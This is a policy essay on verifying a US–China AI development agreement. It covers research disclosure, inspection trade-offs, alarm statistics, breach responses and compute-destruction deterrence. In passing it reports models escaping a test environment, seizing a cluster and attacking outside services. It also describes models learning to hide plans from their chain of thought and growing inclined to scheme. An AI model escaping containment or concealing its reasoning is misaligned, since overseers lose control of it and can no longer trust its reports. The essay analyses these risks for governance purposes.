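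The cause of the acceleration is less clear. AI may have begun to speed up the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years' worth of human research at once and used computing power it had not been able to exploit before. The commenter is not certain of this explanation but thinks METR should have included it. Progress would probably keep accelerating under the first explanation but jump only once under the second, so a government would respond to them differently. To choose between them, analysts would need to know the compute behind each model, the dates of the main experiments and how much of the work AI did, all of which full disclosure would provide.

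Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figures, because the test text and most of the models are private. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. The test sample was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Later models may have trained on code resembling the test sample, which would reduce their loss more than it improved their general ability. Inspectors could settle most of these questions by having the company commit to the text and weights in advance, then repeating the test on a machine they trusted. But repeating the test on 13 models would not show whether the company had left out another.

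Even an accurate loss figure omits reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. This matters because Pachocki wants each company to commit to staying within agreed limits, based on loss and other measures, until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

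Anthropic nevertheless responded on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). No law required this, so one company's openness can evidently prompt another's. But both companies are subject to the same government, and each disclosed a measure of its progress without the methods behind it.

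### Why access is dangerous to grant

Checking conflicts with security when states disclose their methods. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. Each state needs enough access to judge whether the other is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting state and tolerable for the state it inspects. The conflict is worst where permitted and forbidden work share facilities.

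Algorithms are an unusual case because full disclosure would already have given them to the rival, leaving inspectors none to steal. The party with the better algorithms would be certain to lose its secrets, rather than only risking their theft, and would want something in return. It may accept less if it believes its rival would steal most of the methods anyway.

To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily its owner uses them. Daley points out that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. A saboteur would want to know about the bottlenecks, and a thief looking for model weights would want the network layout. Publishing a country's total number of chips would expose little of this. The duty to publish research should therefore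 not cover building plans and security arrangements, which only inspectors need to see.

Military use makes even routine records sensitive. The same cluster may run commercial products, analyse intelligence and support weapons programmes, and a rival that saw chips suddenly shift from commercial to classified work might infer that an operation was near. The armed forces will probably resist disclosing usage logs as well as models. Disagreement over visits to military sites ended the trilateral process with Russia, and those visits would have revealed much less than continuous monitoring would.

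Better technology does not necessarily help, because it improves spying too. Suppose inspectors need hourly power readings to spot an undeclared training run, but a government will release only daily totals because hourly readings would reveal the timing of its laboratories' experiments. New software then lets the inspectors find the run in daily totals. If the same software can also reveal that timing, the government will offer only weekly totals, and the two sides are no closer to a deal. Daley also warns that governments have to consider what a rival might infer from stored data with future tools.

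Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected state should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that the approach would work for frontier compute against a hostile state.

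### What each side would give up

The American government wants to be warned of dangerous Chinese progress and to stay ahead of China. In one report, IFP recommends both talks with China on verification and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, arguing that a longer lead would give Washington more time and leverage. Publishing nearly all American research would give up much of that lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate is right, the United States would permanently give up the secrecy of its algorithms for a deal only slightly more likely than not to last ten years intact.

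China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. A deal would serve those aims if it opened American research, but not if it fixed an American lead in chips. Friedman, who writes a newsletter, says the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security. The Party might therefore prefer weaker AI under its own control to a more capable international project that exposed sensitive research and constrained the armed forces. This is an outsider's interpretation, but negotiators should not assume that Chinese leaders would accept foreign auditors once they understood the risks of AI.

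Friedman thinks these interests leave little room for a bargain. Plan A appeals to Beijing because it offers access to algorithms and time to catch up, but those concessions are the ones most likely to make Washington reject it. Beijing would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment. The objection is strong, though it assumes that each government cares mostly about relative power. If both came to fear losing control of AI more than they feared each other, there would be more room for a bargain.

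Leading companies stand to lose very valuable intellectual property under full disclosure. IFP reports that Altman and Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei have both suggested they would support managing the pace of development, but a company can support slower development and still refuse to publish its methods. Companies that are behind would gain from reading the leaders' records, so the industry would probably not be united against disclosure.

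Some Chinese companies already publish a lot. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024 with a detailed technical report. It reported that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, not counting earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Full disclosure would still demand a lot from DeepSeek, because an inspector would most need to see that earlier work.

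Friedman's other main criticism is that Plan A treats each state as a single actor. In the plan, an alarmed president quickly directs the laboratories, reorganises national compute and commits the country to a ten-year regime. But American laboratories and data centres are private property, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear constitutional claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman also argues that the plan assumes America would have China's command over industry and China would be as open to independent audit as America is. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply much of the technology, would bargain for concessions of their own.

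The plan's supporters have two partial answers. Planned Obsolescence describes a scenario in which frightening AI advances and anxiety about jobs build public demand, and a crude emergency deal then grows into the mature regime. Kokotajlo later came to prefer regulating American companies first, which would give Congress and the courts time to act before any foreign inspector arrived. Neither explains how a deal would survive a new president who opposed it, or why the Chinese security services would co-operate.

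### Where the official talks stand

US and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they included no way to verify this. The two governments also have an AI dialogue in 2026, but IFP treats verification as something the two sides still have to prepare through it, and does not recommend full disclosure of research.

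### Smaller steps

Friedman favours narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Planned Obsolescence describes METR's work as a prototype of the transparency needed for a "Plan A- or B+". Each step below would test something that full disclosure would later depend on.

| Step | What it could verify | What it would leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reports | Whether a party admits to failures that others already know about | Research progress, and incidents nobody else noticed |
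| Reciprocal warning of large training runs | That large runs on declared chips match the notices | Small experiments, later training stages and hidden chips |
| Pilot inspections | That the inspection methods work, and that one site's declaration is true | Every other site |
| Privacy-preserving checks | One narrow claim, such as a run's total compute | Anything outside the claim |
| Filtered access for inspectors | That declared research follows the rules | Research done elsewhere |

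Incident reports would be the easiest disclosures to start with. According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Each government would benefit from learning quickly about a failure like that, wherever it began. If a report might reveal a security flaw, the parties could withhold the technical details until the developer had fixed it. Over time, each side could compare the reports with what it had learned independently, and an unreported incident would be an early sign of how the other side treats its obligations.

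For reciprocal warning, Daley imagines each country having to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Neither side would have to slow down, which makes this easier to accept than a cap. The training run described earlier took 68 days on 16,384 chips, but at the same efficiency it would take less than six days on 200,000. Notice sent on the first day would then leave almost no time for an inspection, so the parties should require several weeks' notice.

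Daley expects the arrangement to appeal to both sides only while neither is sure that a lead would last. A leader that expected a decisive and lasting advantage would have little reason to warn anyone. Notices would also have to cover large amounts of reinforcement learning, because the GPT-4o and o3 comparison shows that a company can make a model much more capable without a new pretraining run.

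Pilot inspections could begin at facilities with nothing to steal. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and hardware testbeds. If two rival countries each built such a data centre, inspectors from each could try to find training runs that the other had deliberately hidden, and both sides would learn how often the methods fail. The Group of Scientific Experts set a nuclear precedent by spending two decades testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

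Joint tests could also limit arguments over how much verification is enough. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither side based its number on the science of detecting explosions, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. If inspectors had measured in advance what three or seven visits could detect, politicians would still have had to choose a number, but opponents would have found it harder to present every imaginable evasion as a fatal flaw.

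The next stage would cover a working commercial data centre in each country. American experience with embedded assessors suggests two conditions. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Treaty inspectors need at least the same right, so that everyone knows when a host has refused them something. A country should also have to announce its withdrawal, unlike the companies in METR's pilot, which could leave without anyone knowing.

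Privacy-preserving checks could then extend monitoring to sites that neither side would open to foreign staff. They suit numerical limits, such as the amount of compute used in a run, much better than questions about whether a new research method is safe. To answer those questions, inspectors would need filtered access to the research, and the United States would probably expect some of its methods to leak. It could ask for matching access in China, while China might ask for relief from export controls. The United States could only partly reverse that relief, because it could stop future sales but could not recover chips already delivered.

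Publishing nearly all research should come last, since neither side could take it back. Several years of filtered access would give Washington some evidence about how much of the American lead publication would give away. If American methods kept appearing in Chinese models within months, publishing them would give away little more of that lead and would let many more people examine the record. If few appeared, Washington would have good reason to keep the filter.

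## Judging ambiguous findings and responding to a breach

Whichever of these steps two governments reach, inspectors will eventually find something that might or might not be a breach. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AI Futures Project's "number one concern" is that regulators will look at something dangerous and approve it. The agreement could therefore fail even if disclosure works as planned.

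### Why seeing the evidence may not settle the question

Rules about dangerous research tend to be vague because nobody yet knows exactly what is dangerous. For example, many AI companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, according to Planned Obsolescence. A model punished for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its chain of thought. Several companies have nevertheless trained on chains of thought by accident. Suppose a company's public logs show that it did so in 2 per cent of its training steps. Everyone could accept that figure and still disagree about whether it is too much, or whether an accident counts as a breach.

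Test results can be just as hard to interpret. In the Indian dataset scenario, which a participant in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion imagined, the American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried that a data centre in the ocean was harming fish. It is also handling complaints about a biased European model and a Brazilian one that is too persuasive. A month after officials decide not to pursue the missing details, a new report suggests that models may have become more inclined to scheme (to pursue hidden goals while appearing to co-operate), and that the Indian technique may be the cause. The regulator takes another month to reach the president, who then has only one uncertain test score with which to persuade other leaders to give up a technique that their companies already use.

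The story is invented and partly a joke, but its delays are typical of a government. In those two months, a company with 200,000 chips could repeat the 68-day training run described earlier about ten times. AI assistants might help the regulator sort complaints faster, but they would do less to speed up bargaining between heads of government.

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that openness would make vague rules easier to enforce. Drafters would not have to foresee every edge case, because informed outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could immediately call out a company that broke the spirit of a rule. In the Indian story, the academics do notice the change and write to the regulator, but nobody with the authority to decide has time to act. Kokotajlo compares public scrutiny to a court with a lawyer on each side, because a rival company has a strong incentive to argue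 that a project is dangerous. But a court also has a judge, and under Plan A the judge is each country's own regulator.

### Reasons to excuse or exaggerate a finding

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the project's supplement on disclosure, describes several ways judgement could go wrong. A company might carry out a training run that is "arguably illegal" and insist that the rules allow it. Auditors might overlook a political bias in a model because they are busy, or because they share it. A corrupt regulator could punish companies it dislikes, and a company that deserved its punishment could claim that the regulator was corrupt. The project expects public records to help courts and voters tell these cases apart. That is plausible within one country, but the United States and China have no court whose rulings on AI both would accept.

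Another critic complains that Plan A sets no standard of conduct for the people who judge the evidence, who must decide, for example, whether a discrepancy in a chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. The critic points out that in the plan's own appendix on how it could fail, the monitoring works but officials explain away the results. The critic wants officials to commit publicly to telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing any harm they cause. Such promises are hard to enforce, and procedural rules would probably achieve more. For instance, each government could be required to write down before an inspection which findings would change its mind, and anyone who had approved a project could be barred from ruling on a complaint against it.

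Governments also have political reasons to misread evidence. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls the "yellow rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many US allies concluded that the American evidence was unreliable. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in penalties.

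Officials who dislike an agreement have the opposite temptation, which is to assume the worst. Daley's example is cavity decoupling, which muffles an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. The technique was real, but its effectiveness depended on geology and on the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and then treat any remaining risk as unacceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every unexplained power reading.

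### How much an alarm should count

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a country has a covert project. An alarm, such as a tip or an odd electricity record, occurs in 80 per cent of cases where a project exists and in 10 per cent of cases where none does. After one alarm, the chance that a project exists is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

Most alarms can be false even if the system catches most covert projects, because innocent cases are far more common. If 20 of 1,000 cases involve a project, and the alarm goes off in 16 of those and in 98 of the 980 innocent cases, about six in seven alarms are false.

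| Evidence so far | Chance of a covert project |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One alarm | 14% |
| One alarm, then a second check that finds nothing | 3.5% |
| Two independent alarms | 57% |
| Three independent alarms | 91% |

The second alarm has to be independent of the first. If two teams of analysts read the same faulty electricity records, both may make the same mistake. If half of the innocent cases that set off the first alarm also set off the second, two alarms would raise the chance of a real breach to only about 21 per cent.

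The result also depends on the starting estimate. An official who started with a 20 per cent estimate of the chance of a covert project would raise it to 67 per cent after one alarm, while one who started at 0.5 per cent would raise it to 4 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence, so a disagreement between governments doesn't prove that either is acting in bad faith.

To decide what to do, a government can compare two harms. Let *B* be the harm that a measure would prevent if the project is real, and *C* the harm it would do if the country is innocent. The measure is worthwhile if the chance of a project is greater than

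*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If an inspection has a *C* of 1 and a *B* of 20, it is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above about 5 per cent, so a single alarm is enough. Sanctions with a *C* of 30 and the same *B* are worthwhile only above 60 per cent, and even two alarms fall slightly short of that. These values are invented, but an agreement should make inspections easy to trigger and penalties much harder to trigger. But if a government believes that a rival's covert project would lead to the government's own defeat, *B* becomes enormous, and the government may consider drastic action after a single alarm.

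If inspectors ran this test every month, a country that kept every rule would still have about a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A real covert project might never produce clearer evidence than a false alarm does. If China diverted chips as competently as the AI Futures Project thinks it could, American officials might see several ambiguous signs and never be sure whether it had broken the agreement.

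### From a query to a sanction

Ikle argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection is not enough to deter a government. According to Roberts, Ikle later divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have had without the agreement. They are a weak deterrent, because a country that cheats is no worse off than before if it is caught and gains if it is not. Punitive measures leave the cheating country worse off, but the injured country also has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Ikle expected little from world opinion, because he thought people forget quickly.

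Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow, with graduated penalties and a rapid procedure for challenges. Speed matters because inspectors can't prevent a forbidden run if they find it after the developer has trained and copied the model. Kokotajlo similarly points out that if auditors visited once a month, a company would have a month to act after they left.

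Nobody has negotiated such a timetable. The one below is only an illustration, based on the training run described earlier.

| Step | What triggers it | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One alarm | Answer within 24 hours | The operator preserves all logs and weights |
| Inspection | No answer, or one that does not explain the alarm | Inspectors arrive within another 48 hours | The operator pauses the suspected run |
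| Suspension | A second independent alarm, or refusal of an inspection | Same day, with a review after 14 days | Work stops at the site, and inspections increase elsewhere |
| Sanction | A joint panel finds a breach | Decision within 30 days | The country loses new chips or access to markets |

Even this schedule could be too slow for a hidden site with 500,000 chips, which could finish the run in just over two days, before inspectors arrived. It works better for smaller covert sites and for disputes in declared data centres, where inspectors already have access and can order a pause immediately.

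Pausing an innocent run would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million a day, based on the $60 million to $120 million estimated for the example run. Making the government that asked for the inspection pay for the delay when inspectors find nothing would discourage frivolous complaints.

A government's refusal to allow an inspection is evidence that it has a covert project. If governments with covert projects would refuse eight times as often as innocent ones, a refusal should count as much as a second alarm. But an innocent government might refuse to protect a military site, so the agreement should offer it another way to address the suspicion, such as letting inspectors from a neutral country count its chips.

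Earlier arms treaties gave governments a place to raise suspicions with each other directly. Roberts notes that the 1972 strategic arms agreements created a Standing Consultative Commission, whose work included compliance questions, and that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles created a similar body. There, a government can correct an honest mistake without public humiliation. Under full disclosure, academics and rival companies would raise many of the alarms in public, so an AI commission would have much less time to resolve them before politicians took fixed positions.

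Sanctions have a mixed record. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci considered them instrumental in North Korea's nuclear concessions in the 1990s, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. China and the United States would be much harder to punish, and other countries might not help. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Plan A itself may offer the most promising penalty. If the two governments jointly controlled the supply of new chips, they could gradually reduce a violator's share.

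### Mutually assured compute destruction

For the most serious breaches, Plan A relies on what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both. New chips in each country would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. Each country would also build its new data centres within its rival's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's nearby sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres outside Washington.

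The threat is designed to hurt the government that carries it out, so that neither government would use it in a trade dispute. For lesser disputes, Kokotajlo expects governments to use tariffs and other ordinary diplomatic pressure.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to suffer the same in return. But if the United States broke the AI deal and China destroyed American data centres in response, China would lose its own too. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, both governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. A government that hesitated for a few days could lose its chance to respond.

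Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. In one scenario he discusses, a new American president favours faster AI, and US companies announce they have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other countries are only half convinced, but they don't think the danger justifies wrecking their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo still considers this better than no deal, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

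The delay would also leave far more compute available for a race. Davidson calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator might finish before anyone responded, or copy its model weights elsewhere just before losing its data centres.

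Davidson suggests that, as compute grows, highly reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. The risk of false alarms is a strong objection to this. If such a system checked both countries every hour and gave a false alarm only once in a million checks, it would still have about a 16 per cent chance of destroying data centres by mistake over ten years.

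The threat would also work poorly against a covert project, because its chips would have no remote switch and would not be in Mongolia or Canada. If total compute had grown a hundredfold and the two governments destroyed all the new data centres, the hidden chips' share of the remaining compute would rise a hundredfold.

### Sabotage without a treaty

A related proposal from 2025, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), does not need a treaty. Each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's project, for instance by corrupting a training run, if the project looked like a bid for dominance. Its proposers recommend that states clearly communicate how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and share some information about what happens inside them.

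Sabotage can deter a rival only if each state can see what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this kind of deterrence needs red lines that states can monitor. It also needs security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep criminals from getting the models but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. If a company could reach a forbidden capability by adding a little training to an existing model, rival states might have no warning.

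Full disclosure would help states judge ambiguous findings, because they would not have to rely on spies to see what happened in declared data centres. They would still be uncertain about covert projects, and a government might have to decide whether to sabotage a suspected project after one or two ambiguous alarms. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that someone in the chain of command might not receive an order, and predicts that such a regime would be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving. It notes that an unrestrained race carries its own risk of escalation.

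### What each side keeps if the agreement collapses

An agreement may collapse without any breach of its AI rules. Astral Codex Ten cites the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty, which broke down in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and expired in 2026.

Under Plan A, each country would keep roughly its pre-deal stock of chips in storage, safe from destruction. The table combines Davidson's figures for each side's share of compute with the growth estimate above, and sets the world's pre-deal stock at 1.

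| | Compute in 2040, with the deal in force | Compute left after destruction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,500 | 0.8 |
| China | 2,000 | 0.08 |
| Rest of the world | 4,500 | 0.12 |

Everyone would lose nearly all their compute, but China would go from having more than half as much as the United States to having a tenth as much. That gives China less reason than the United States to carry out the threat, so an American government might not take a Chinese warning seriously.

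Besides chips, both countries would keep the published algorithms, any surviving copies of model weights, and whatever they had hidden. Forethought warns that they would also have a stock of published but banned techniques that a violator could start using almost at once. China would probably have caught up in chip design as well, and Davidson fears that its industrial strength could then help it win a renewed race.

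Davidson would therefore begin by limiting new data centres and letting algorithms improve slowly, which would leave less compute to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The plan also works less well under full disclosure, because covert projects could copy published algorithms but not data centres.

Whichever approach they choose, the parties could make a collapse of the agreement less sudden by requiring six months' notice of withdrawal and keeping inspectors in place until the notice expired. Nobody could force a government to honour these terms, but expelling the inspectors early would give its rival a strong reason to suspect that it was already racing to develop AI.
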